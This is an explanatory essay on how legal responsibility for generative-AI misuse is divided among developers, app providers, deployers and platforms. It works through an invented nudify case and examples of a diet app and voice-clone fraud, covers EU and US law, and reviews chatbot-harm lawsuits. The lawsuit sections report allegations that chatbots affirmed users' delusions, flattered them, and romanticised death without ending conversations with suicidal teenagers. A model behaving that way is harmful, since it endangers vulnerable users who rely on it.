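# Separating kinds of harm before assigning responsibility for AI misuse

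## The actors behind an AI output, and four kinds of harm

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Some people use it to commit old offences, such as fraud and blackmail, and to do a few harmful things that used to take rare skill, such as turning a stranger's photograph into a convincing nude. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) among the documented misuses, but notes that systematic data on how common and severe these are remain limited. NCII includes both real and synthetic pictures.

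A case of AI misuse usually involves several companies and at least one person, and the law has to settle which of them answers for it. Much of the debate starts with which actor should pay: the company that trained the model, the one that sold the app, the platform that spread the result, or only the user who asked for it. Another approach first sorts the harm into four kinds (harm to persons, illegal artifacts, enabling capability, and harm to reputation or markets), then considers who should answer for each. Judging that approach requires terms for the actors, the harms, and what people mean by "responsible".

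### Nine contributors to one picture

In this invented case, a swimming teacher in Ghent has fallen out with her former business partner. He copies her portrait from the swimming school's website, uploads it to an online photo-retouching shop and asks for a nude version, which he receives twenty seconds later. He posts it on a social network under her full name, and eleven families cancel their lessons within a week. The network removes the post nine days after she reports it.

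The man, a customer of the retouching shop, supplied the portrait and a one-sentence request, paid a few euros, and meant to do harm. Other people supplied almost everything else. A data supplier gathered several hundred million captioned photographs from the web, including nudes, and sold access to them. A developer, the organisation that trains a model, used those photographs to train an image generator on chips rented from a compute provider. The developer published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can run, and a hosting site offered them for download. A small company then fine-tuned the model, meaning it trained the model further on a narrower set of pictures, so that it generated more convincing bodies. An app provider bought the adapted model, built a photo editor around it and sold the editor under its own brand. The retouching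 shop licensed the editor and ran it for customers on its website. The last actor was the social network, a platform, meaning a service that hosts or spreads content, whoever or whatever made it.

This series of actors is the AI value chain. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe it as modular, which lets each company specialise but also disperses control over the whole. They contrast it with older AI that does a single task. A firm that builds a credit-scoring model often builds it together with the lender, so both know the use and can foresee most of what might go wrong. The developer of a general image model supplies people it will never meet, for purposes it may never have considered, although no one in the business can still claim not to have considered that people might use such a model to undress people in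 photographs. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, place the recipient at the far end of the chain. The recipient, who in the Ghent case is the teacher, feels the effects of an AI's action but had no part in producing them.

### Providers, deployers and suppliers in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines some of these actors in *Article 3*. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

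The app company is therefore a provider, and so is the developer if its model counts as general-purpose. The retouching shop is a deployer. The man who ordered the picture is probably neither, because he acted out of a private grudge. If he had opened a rival swimming school and ordered the picture to win her pupils, he would arguably be a deployer. The Act also has roles for importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers, but none for a data supplier, a compute provider or a social network as such. The site that hosts the weights is hard to place because a distributor makes an AI system available on the market, and bare weights are a model that somebody still has to build into a system.

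A separate provision, on responsibilities along the value chain, covers suppliers who fall outside the main roles. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they offer is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a developer whose weights anyone can download would sign an agreement with each downloader.

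Under the same article, the provider's role can pass from one company to another. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants. The original company is then no longer that system's provider. It must still hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

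None of this helps the teacher much, because the "high-risk" category covers uses such as recruitment and safety parts of regulated products, and a consumer photo editor almost certainly falls outside it. The think tank CERRE also observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's predefined roles.

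One company can hold several roles at once. The AI Act's definition of a "downstream provider", a company that builds a model into a system, applies whether the model is its own or someone else's. In the Grok episode of sexualised images on X, one corporate group trained the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform. EU legislators had such groups in mind when they amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation gives the Commission's AI Office supervision of systems whose model and application come from the same undertaking, with some exceptions, and gives the Commission supervisory powers over AI embedded in very large platforms. Combining the roles in one company reduces the number of parties that could be responsible, but leaves open which of that company's acts (training, selling or hosting) was wrong.

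Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the companies in the middle of the chain that adapt a model to a specific use. They warn that in the Act, "deployer" means what they call the user. The Act's meaning is safer to keep, since companies have legal duties under the Act.

### Three senses of "responsible"

Someone who calls the retouching shop responsible for the picture might mean that the shop should have stopped it, should explain how it happened, or should pay.

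A duty to prevent harm falls on whoever could act before the damage, whether or not they are blameworthy. For large organisations, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) proposes in *Designing Responsibility* naming in advance particular people who must monitor and correct the organisation's structure, so that if they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. For the photo editor, this might be an employee who checks before each release whether the software will undress a clothed portrait, and who has the power to hold the release back.

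An actor with a duty to explain owes the explanation to an audience with standing to ask for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the injured person, asks questions, passes judgment and sometimes imposes sanctions. Cooper and colleagues point out that the accountable actor need not have caused the harm directly. It may owe the explanation because it is the one able to give it. The shop's logs, for example, would show who uploaded the portrait and when, whether or not the shop did anything wrong.

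Liability is the duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral blame require a causal link to the outcome, some awareness of what might follow, and freedom to act otherwise. Legal liability can apply without these conditions. Legislators sometimes assign it to a party because that party has insurance or enough money to pay.

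An Italian case shows how easily people confuse different senses of responsibility. Four students uploaded to YouTube a video of themselves assaulting a disabled person, and Google, which owns YouTube, took it down two months later, after a request from the police. A judge convicted three Google executives under data protection law, ruling that the company had not taken adequate precautions against privacy violations. An appeal court later acquitted them. Critics of the verdict replied that no platform could realistically approve every upload, while its defenders thought it immoral to exempt a company from liability for damage that resulted from its profitable business. The critics were denying a duty to prevent the harm, whereas the defenders were asserting a duty to pay for it. One could consistently hold that Google had no duty to screen the video beforehand, had a duty to remove it promptly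 once told, and owed the victim money for the delay, without holding that its executives should be prosecuted.

### What a claimant has to prove

Rules of liability differ in how much someone has to prove about the defendant's conduct or state of mind.

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. For example, a buyer injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the maker cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Wang and colleagues note that product liability applies to every party in the chain of commerce and leaves those parties to settle among themselves who finally pays. The component parts doctrine gives suppliers of parts some protection. They are liable only if the component itself was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if they took a substantial part in building it in. This protection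 depends on being able to distinguish the component from the finished product. After fine-tuning, nobody can cleanly divide the model behind the Ghent picture into what the developer made and what the adapter added, so a court would have to reconstruct each modification and its connection to the harm. Wang and colleagues expect such litigation to be long and expensive.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a harm that a sensible person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Foreseeability is the main limit on liability for negligence, and a large part of why courts hesitate to hold makers of general-purpose products liable for what buyers do with them. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. But the defendant need not have foreseen the exact event. Thompson, discussing executives and their subordinates, thinks it is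 enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The app provider has a weak defense under this test, much weaker than the data supplier's, because it bought a model that someone had tuned to render bodies and put it behind an upload button.

Other rules apply only to a defendant who knew of the harm or intended it. In many legal systems, a platform is liable for a user's post only if it learns of the post and leaves it up, which is why the nine days matter. The European Union's 2026 amendment, which bans AI systems that generate NCII or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), applies a standard resembling negligence to providers and one based on purpose to deployers. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to generate such material, or by marketing one without reasonable and adequate safeguards when the material is a reasonably foreseeable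 and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. If the retouching shop only wanted to retouch wedding photographs, it seems not to have broken the ban, even though the editor lacked safeguards, but the provider may have. The former partner is a private person, not a deployer, so he would have to be held responsible under ordinary criminal and civil law.

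Secondary liability is liability for helping or inducing someone else's wrong. It requires a first wrongdoer and, in most versions, some knowledge or intent on the helper's part. An adapter that had advertised its weights on forums as good for undressing people would be a natural target, but a compute provider that had rented chips to a developer long before would not.

When several parties are liable, the law must also determine how much each one owes. Suppose a court puts the teacher's loss at €50,000 and assigns 60 per cent of it to the former partner, who has no money, 30 per cent to the app provider and 10 per cent to the social network. Under joint liability, she can collect the whole €50,000 from any of them, and if the app provider pays, it can try to recover the others' shares. Under divided liability, each owes only its own share, so she gets €15,000 from the app provider and €5,000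 from the network, and loses the remaining €30,000. The choice of rule determines whether the victim or the other wrongdoers bear the risk that one of them cannot pay or cannot be found, and it may matter more than the percentages when the user is an anonymous account.

### The problem of many hands

Blame is harder to divide by percentages than it sounds. Thompson (1980), writing about public officials, argued that when many people contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. This is the problem of many hands, and he thought that both of the usual answers, responsibility by rank and collective responsibility, distort the idea of responsibility. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing, in an essay she later revisited with Cooper and colleagues. Software is made by companies in which nobody makes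 all the decisions. It includes modules that other firms wrote, interacts with other programs, and runs on hardware that may itself fail. The most visible cause of an accident may therefore be far removed from anyone's decision. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, overconfidence and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and any one of these alone might not have killed anyone.

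AI increases the number of people behind an output and divides the relevant knowledge among them. Cooper and colleagues observe that machine-learning systems often contain pre-trained models built by many people, though they regard tracing a harm through those layers as a solvable technical problem. Reed and colleagues are more pessimistic, because nobody involved knows everything relevant. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how the models will be used, while users know the use without knowing the weaknesses. The companies in between, which customise the model for the setting in which harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. However, this analysis concerns AI that acts unexpectedly, and the Ghent editor did exactly what its user asked. When misuse is deliberate, at least one person's knowledge and intention are not in doubt.

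When many actors contribute to a harm, each can say that someone else would have done the same. The site that hosted the weights can point out that four other sites hosted them too. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. If we accept it from one actor, we have to accept it from all the others, and then no one is responsible. Thompson would instead count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

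His other piece of advice bears more directly on sorting harms. He argues that when an outcome is described too generally, no culprit appears, but a more exact description often reveals one. "The environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill" can't be attributed to anyone in particular, but "the failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well" can. The same is true of the Ghent case. "The damage that picture did" is too broad to assign to any one party, but "the editor returned a nude from a clothed portrait" points to the app provider and perhaps the adapter, and "the post stayed up for nine days after a report" points to the network.

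### Four kinds of harm

Harm to persons is injury to someone's body, mind, privacy, dignity or property. This category includes the swimming teacher and, because it covers property, fraud victims such as a pensioner who sends her savings to a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice.

An illegal artifact is material that is unlawful to make, hold or share, whether or not it has hurt an identified person. CSAM is the clearest example. The European Union's 2026 regulation also treats wholly synthetic CSAM as a grave threat, partly because it risks normalising sexual violence against children. Because the material itself is illegal, a defendant does not rebut the charge by showing that the child in the picture never existed.

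An enabling capability is something a model or tool can do that makes another person's wrongful act possible or easier. The photo editor's ability to undress people in images is one example. Governments worry more that a general model might help a novice develop a biological weapon, although Wang and colleagues stress that the novice would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. An enabling capability is a harm only in a loose sense, since nobody has suffered anything yet. In the AI Act's terms it is a risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. It belongs among the four kinds of harm because lawmakers impose duties on those who supply it, sometimes well before any injury.

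Reputational or market harm is loss of standing, income or market share by someone outside the AI company; the company's own bad press does not count. People have sued over false statements chatbots made about them, and copyright owners have sued over outputs that closely resemble their work. This kind of harm overlaps with harm to persons, because a humiliating picture injures both dignity and standing. The working distinction is that dignity is injured even if no viewer thinks less of the victim, while loss of standing depends on what other people come to believe or do.

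The EU AI Act sorts harms differently in its definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no separate category for a ruined reputation or for a dangerous capability that has not yet led to harm. Four questions show how the four kinds of harm in this section differ.

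| Kind of harm | Who suffers the injury? | When is the wrong complete? | What does the claimant or prosecutor have to prove? | Which remedy helps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to persons | An identifiable person | When the injury occurs | Injury, causation and, outside strict liability, fault | Stopping the injury; compensation; punishment |
| Illegal artifact | Perhaps no identifiable person; the law protects a group or the public | When someone makes, holds or shares the material | That the material is of the forbidden kind and the defendant made, held or shared it, usually knowingly | Removal, destruction, criminal penalties |
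| Enabling capability | Nobody yet; later, whoever the misuse reaches | For a safety duty, on unsafe supply; for secondary liability, once another person commits the wrong | Foreseeable misuse and missing safeguards, or knowledge or intent | Safeguards, limits on access, withdrawal |
| Reputational or market harm | A person or business with standing or income to lose | When the audience or the market reacts, or earlier where the law presumes damage | A false statement, copying or another wrong, and often a resulting loss | Correction, a court order to stop, damages |

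These answers are typical, but national laws sometimes differ. The Ghent picture falls under all four headings, and changing one fact at a time shows what each heading covers.

The picture is a harm to a person because it injures the teacher's privacy and dignity. She has to show that it depicts her, that she did not consent, and who made or spread it. Her first priority is to have it removed, and her second is compensation. If the software had invented a face that belonged to no real person, nobody would have this kind of complaint.

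Whether the picture is also an illegal artifact depends on the country. Wang and colleagues report that legislators have begun to respond to NCII with criminal offences, civil claims and duties to take material down. Where making such an image is itself an offence, the offence was complete before any parent saw the picture, and the prosecutor need not mention the cancelled lessons. This charge would probably also fail if the picture showed an invented adult's face, but an invented child's face would not prevent a charge in a country that outlaws synthetic CSAM.

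The enabling capability existed before the man uploaded anything, and it remains after the network deletes the post. Filtering, refusing requests, or withdrawing the editor from sale helps, but withdrawal does not remove copies already downloaded if the weights were published. If he had paid a human retoucher who used ordinary software, there would still be a victim and perhaps an illegal image, but hardly an AI capability to complain about.

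The harm to the teacher's reputation and income is the loss of the eleven families who cancelled. To recover the lost fees, the teacher has to show that they cancelled because of the picture. Deleting it won't bring the families back, but a public correction might bring back some. If the man had kept the picture on his phone without sharing it, there would be no harm of this kind, though the law might still treat the file as an illegal artifact.

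Harm-first allocation, the proposal under test, starts by identifying which of the four kinds of harm has occurred. It then assigns each kind to the actors best placed to answer for it, even if this splits responsibility for a single picture among several actors. Rival schemes start with the actors and assign responsibility based on who had control, who knew, or who can afford to pay.

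## Harm to persons: injury, abuse and fraud

Harm to persons requires an identifiable victim and an injury that has already happened, but not unlawful material or a malicious user. The victim may be someone who never used the AI, like the swimming teacher in Ghent whose picture was produced by a photo editor. The victim may also be the customer. In the best-known American lawsuits over AI, a teenager or an adult talked to a chatbot for weeks or months and then died by suicide or lost touch with reality. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the reader ignores it, nobody has suffered harm in this sense, though the advice may be a sign of a dangerous capability.

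### Users and third parties as victims

Two deaths in Greenwich, Connecticut, led to separate claims over harm to a chatbot's user and harm to someone else. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's heirs sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that the chatbot intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's estate sued separately over his suicide. According to Daily Journal (2026), a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt the estate's case, doubting that the state court case over Adams's death would resolve every issue in it.

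The two suits make much the same legal claims, but the estates are in different positions. Soelberg was a customer who could have read a warning, and a court can weigh his own conduct against his estate's claim. His mother had agreed to nothing, and no warning on his screen would have reached her. But her heirs must explain why a software company should pay for a killing that someone else committed.

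Whether the user is at risk or endangers somebody else matters most for prevention. When the user is at risk, the provider is the only other party to the conversation, and parents and doctors may see none of it. The provider can end a session, show a helpline or test whether its model agrees with delusions, and the model's developer can reduce that tendency in training. When the user endangers somebody else, warning the user does little. Refusing the request, closing the account, or alerting the police or the intended victim helps more, but the provider can do this only if it notices the danger. Those outside the AI value chain, such as a gun shop or a bank, may be better placed to notice it.

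Third-party cases therefore depend largely on what the provider knew. In response to a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In suits over another mass shooting, the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson PC (2026) alleges that the company did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert law enforcement. If a court accepts the firm's allegation, a defence based on ignorance would be much weaker.

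A San Francisco judge faced an easier version of the problem when a woman sued because she expected her ex-boyfriend to plan threats with ChatGPT. The judge granted two remedies that only OpenAI could have supplied. The ex-boyfriend's account stayed blocked, and OpenAI was told to give the woman's lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported.

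### Suing over a chatbot as a defective product

An American claimant usually pleads product liability and negligence together. Product liability is more attractive because it is strict, so the claimant need not prove fault, but it applies only to products. Megan Garcia tested whether it covers a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented personalities. She sued the app's operator, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

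Character Technologies argued that it provided a service rather than a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let much of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Mondaq describes the product question as still open, which is largely consistent with the ruling because the court was deciding only whether the case could proceed. Courts had already disagreed over whether to treat social media as a product. One in California found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court there examined each function separately. OpenAI now calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its own cases.

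If the chatbot is a product, the claimant must then show a defect. Courts mostly judge a design by two tests, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and whether a feasible alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they invoke consumer expectations. They also allege facts relevant to the second test. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

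A petition that accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists features that other families' lawyers consider defective. These include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, and sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels. Developers can measure how often a model encourages a suicidal user and use that figure to decide whether to release it, so they have only a partial defence if they reply that nobody programmed any particular sentence. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses some words over others, but a company can measure the rate of harmful responses without being able to predict each one.

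Causation is harder for the families to prove, because they must show that the defect was a substantial cause of the death, and suicide rarely has a single cause. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT. Under that argument, Adam was both the misuser and the victim. Under product law, makers are generally expected to guard against misuse they can foresee.

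A negligence claim avoids the dispute about products, since a provider can also be liable for a careless service. The claimant has to prove a duty of care, a failure to meet it, causation and damage. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs in four of the eight cases in the families' petition use a shortcut called negligence per se, which counts breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim as carelessness. The petition cites California's crime of aiding or encouraging suicide, but that crime requires a deliberate act, which will be difficult to prove against a company whose software wrote the messages.

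If OpenAI wins the argument that ChatGPT is a service, it could also face new legal problems. The law firm Epstein Becker Green cites a March 2026 suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and accuses it of practising law without a licence.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". To use this defence, a company must run an online service, face a claim that treats it as a publisher, and show that the content came from someone else. Chatbot companies have most difficulty meeting the last condition, because chatbots compose their own sentences. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) considers Section 230 irrelevant to output that a language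 model generates itself.

The lawyer and computer scientist Peter Henderson was more cautious in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). He noted that Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court had suggested generative AI would probably fall outside the section, but Henderson thought the defence might survive for a system that only pieces together passages from other people's web pages. He also saw a perverse incentive, because the more a developer shapes its model's answers, even to make them safer, the less it can claim to be passing on someone else's words.

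Companies that do carry other people's content have also found the section less reliable. In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media. Her lawyers had attributed the harm to the product rather than the posts, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

The free-speech defence does not depend on who supplied the content. Henderson and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley argued in 2023 that the US Constitution's First Amendment probably protects speech-like AI output. Developers may have a right to speak through a model, and users have a right to receive what it produces. In *Garcia*, the court allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights but declined at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech.

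The law does not protect all speech. The law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. An opponent of the chatbot suits replies in the same article that people should be free to create works without fearing a jury because a tiny fraction of the audience behaves harmfully.

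Families have tried to avoid both defences by suing over design features, such as memory, flattery and missing age checks. This tactic is sensible, but to prove that the design led to a death, families have to quote what the chatbot wrote, and the case then starts to look like one about words again.

### Where the American cases stand

*Garcia* will not resolve these questions, because Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Google's presence among the defendants may be the most important part of the case for AI value chains. Hilbert notes that Google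 remained in the suit, although it had not deployed the app, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The case settled before any appeal court could rule on that theory.

*Raine* is still pending. In February 2026 a judge coordinated it with eleven other cases in San Francisco, over the Raines' objection. Plaintiffs' lawyers said in July that they expected at least 50 suits. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. By December the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, and the product-or-service question was still central, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

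On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June, also naming Altman as a defendant. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

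AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that these suits rest on state consumer protection laws. Under such laws, a state can generally win a deception case by showing that a company misled its customers, without proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, according to Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026). Nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

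### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American lawyers still dispute. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product however the maker supplies it, so a chatbot that runs in the cloud qualifies. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state is late, victims there cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company. Older software stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification, for example through an update, counts as a new release.

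Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It compensates death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers the loss of data not used professionally and damage to property, except for the defective product itself and things used exclusively for work. A victim can recover the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost during a hospital stay, but compensation for pain or grief depends on national law. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. Much of what counts here as harm to persons is therefore outside the directive. For example, the Ghent teacher could not claim for the humiliation of an intimate image unless it had made her ill.

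A victim can sue the manufacturer, which includes a provider under the AI Act, and also the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into the product. If either company is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Distributors are liable if they fail to name a responsible company within a month of a request. Online marketplaces can be liable on similar terms if they lead consumers to believe that they are the seller. The directive does not make deployers or social networks liable as such, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

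The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. The defendant may then try to disprove it.

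In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Victims whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover mostly have to rely on national fault law or special regimes such as data protection.

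### A diet app built on another company's model

Suppose a company in Rotterdam sells a diet app through an app store. The app runs on a general-purpose model that the company rents over the internet from a developer in California. A bus driver tells the app that he has chronic kidney disease. To save money, the company sends the model only recent messages, so two weeks later the model no longer receives his diagnosis. When he asks how to eat less salt, the app recommends a potassium-based substitute, which suits many people but is dangerous for him. He spends a week in hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm and loses two months' wages.

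If he lives in California, his best claim is against the app company. He can base it on the shortened memory, a design feature, so Section 230 and the First Amendment offer the company little protection. The company would probably argue that the app is a service, and he would then need to prove carelessness, which does not look difficult on these facts.

The developer can rely on the component parts doctrine, and will say that any model would have made the same mistake without being told about the user's kidney disease. The injured user could answer that a model fit for consumers should ask about kidney disease before recommending potassium. The app store's liability is unclear, because American courts have disagreed about whether online marketplaces count as sellers. If the user ignored a clear warning to consult a doctor, a jury could reduce his award.

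If he lives in Utrecht, and the app reached the market after the new rules took effect, the app company is the manufacturer and cannot avoid liability by calling its app a service or by adding an exclusion to its terms. The developer may be liable as the maker of a component, but it has a defence if the defect came from the app's design, which the missing diagnosis suggests. If both are liable, he can recover his full damages from either. The app store can avoid liability by promptly naming the Rotterdam company, provided the store did not present the app as its own.

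A clinic that had recommended the app to its patients would be a deployer at most, and he could sue it only under national law. If the developer had instead given its model away as free software outside any commercial activity, he could not sue the developer under the directive, and the app company would be liable for the whole injury. His own carelessness could reduce his compensation in the EU as well, but a third party's contribution to the injury could not.

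### Money lost to a cloned voice

These rules don't fit fraud well. Suppose a pensioner sends her savings of €18,000 to a man who phones her using a clone of her grandson's voice. The cloning tool worked as its maker intended, the fraudster chose the words, and her loss is purely financial. Her claim would fail under the EU directive for that last reason alone. American product liability is also mostly limited to physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

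She could try secondary liability, but would have to show that the tool's maker knew enough about the fraud. In 2023 the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for helping the terrorist group ISIS recruit. Henderson explains that this was partly because it was hard to establish that the companies knew their platforms were aiding the specific act. A voice-cloning company with a million customers could make the same argument, unless someone had already reported the fraudster. If the fraudster had put the cloned voice in an advertisement on a social network, Section 230 would give the network a strong defence, since the advertiser supplied the recording, but would give a much weaker defence to the company whose software generated the voice.

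The maker could have required the grandson to read a consent statement aloud before the software copied his voice. That would stop some fraudsters, but others would switch to a tool without the check. The pensioner's bank could see an elderly customer sending an unusually large sum to a new recipient. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most individuals whom fraudsters trick into making domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, and nobody has to establish whether the voice was real. American law gives these victims less protection, because its main safeguards cover transfers that someone else makes without the customer's permission.

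The British rule supports one part of harm-first allocation, because starting from the victim's loss leads to the banks, which a search limited to the AI value chain would miss. But it also shows that "harm to persons" is too broad a heading to be the only basis for assigning responsibility, since the actors best placed to protect a pensioner's savings can't help a suicidal teenager.

### Lawful words and an injured mind

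Some of the hardest claims concern output in which most individual sentences are unobjectionable. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later to discuss Stoic philosophy. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. According to Focal News's account of the lawsuit, ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted. When Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March, it allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers.

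This case is easy to classify because the category depends on the injury, not on whether the material was lawful. Assigning responsibility is harder. Seneca's work is widely sold, and before the first sign of danger the provider had little more reason to intervene than a philosophy teacher would. The stronger complaint is that ChatGPT continued in the same way after that sign, which only the provider could detect and change. A court would have to judge the conversation as a whole, since few of its messages would look wrongful alone.

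Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 630,000 people if 900 million use ChatGPT each week. With numbers that large, OpenAI can hardly argue that such users were unforeseeable. But many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so a disturbing chat log does not prove that the chatbot caused the illness.

A claimant who survives without bodily injury faces another obstacle, because American courts have traditionally been wary of negligence claims for mental distress alone and often look for a physical injury or at least physical danger. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, brought one of the coordinated suits over psychological harm. He had used ChatGPT as a work tool for nearly two years before it changed without warning, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*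 (2025). The EU directive requires psychological harm to be a medically recognised condition, so a similar claim there might depend on a diagnosis.

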